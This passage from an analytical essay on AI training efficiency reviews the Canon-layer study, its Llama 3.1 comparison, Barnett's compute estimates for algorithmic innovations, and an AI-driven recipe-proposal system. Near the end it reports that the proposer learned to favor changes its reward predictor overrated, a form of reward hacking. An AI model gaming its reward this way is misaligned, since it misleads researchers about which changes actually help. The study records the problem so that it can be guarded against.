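The largest saving comes with the smallest gain in accuracy, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on a trillion tokens improves so slowly that matching even a small gain takes many more tokens. The measurement method could also bias the multipliers in either direction. MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so a noisy curve can cross the target early by luck, overstating the saving. But the Canon model crosses the target before its learning rate has fully decayed, which understates the saving. Benchmark averages at the end of training avoid both problems, and they are also higher for Canon.

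The study is therefore good evidence that Canon layers help and that the earlier null result was a false negative, though better training text may have helped reveal the gain. Another team should repeat the comparison, because Allen-Zhu is testing a method from his own line of research.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Allen-Zhu also reports that the 8-billion-parameter Canon model matches Llama 3.1 8B with one fifteenth of the training budget. Most of that difference has little to do with Canon. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks for models with about 8 billion parameters:

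| Model | Training text | Tokens (trillions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's transformer | FineWeb-Edu | 1 | 53.2 |
| NVIDIA's transformer | DCLM | 1 | 57.0 |
| NVIDIA's transformer | Nemotron-CC | 1 | 60.1 |
| Allen-Zhu's transformer | Nemotron-CC | 1 | 62.6 |
| Same, with Canon | Nemotron-CC | 1 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's own | 15 | 63.2 |

Even without Canon, Allen-Zhu's model comes within 0.6 points of Llama 3.1 on the same small budget. Changing the training text moves the score by 6.9 points. Allen-Zhu's setup scores 2.5 points higher than NVIDIA's on the same text, and Canon adds 1.0 point.

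Meta's training text probably differs from all three public datasets, so these numbers can't show exactly how much of the fifteenfold saving came from each change. They suggest that better data accounts for much of it and Canon for little. Comparing against Llama 3.1 8B also inflates the ratio. Meta trained that model on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far past the point where additional tokens are an efficient use of compute, and included code and many languages, which these benchmarks barely measure.

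### The cost of finding and testing an innovation

If small experiments can miss real gains, a cheap discovery may need expensive confirmation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the training runs in the paper that introduced it:

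| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, often because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. Among the rest, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP.

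Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if governments had limited researchers to the training compute of GPT-2, or to eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, particularly since researchers would use scarce compute more carefully.

These estimates leave out failed experiments, unpublished preliminary work and, most importantly here, later tests at larger scale. By the 6ND rule, one of the 8-billion-parameter runs in the Canon study took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,200 times as much as all the experiments in the original transformer paper. That run cost roughly $100,000. Under a strict compute limit, researchers might still invent many of the same methods but be unable to tell which ones help large models. Barnett's list can't be used to test this, because it contains only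 methods that well-funded developers had already chosen.

Predicting the results of experiments without running them would save compute when choosing which improvements to adopt. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, using two AI models. One proposes changes to a training recipe, and the other uses records of real experiments to predict how much each change will lower the loss. The predictions serve as rewards for training the first model. Testing every proposal would have been impractical, since Lin, Wang and colleagues estimate that 25,600 runs of a model with 486 million parameters would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

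Given two proposals for the same recipe, the predictor picked the better one 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lin and colleagues periodically ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the predictor's records. Without these updates, accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, because the proposer learned to favor changes that the predictor overrated. In one case, the proposer kept suggesting an optimizer change that was predicted to help but made the model worse when tested. This is the same problem as picking the best of many noisy runs, except that the errors come from the predictor.

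With updates, the system used only 200 real runs and produced better proposals than a stronger AI model that could consult 300 experimental records. It could therefore help researchers decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests, because 39% of its proposals for ordinary language models still made the models worse. Lin and colleagues measured gains at each recipe's own size and budget, so even a correct prediction doesn't show that a change will help a much larger model.
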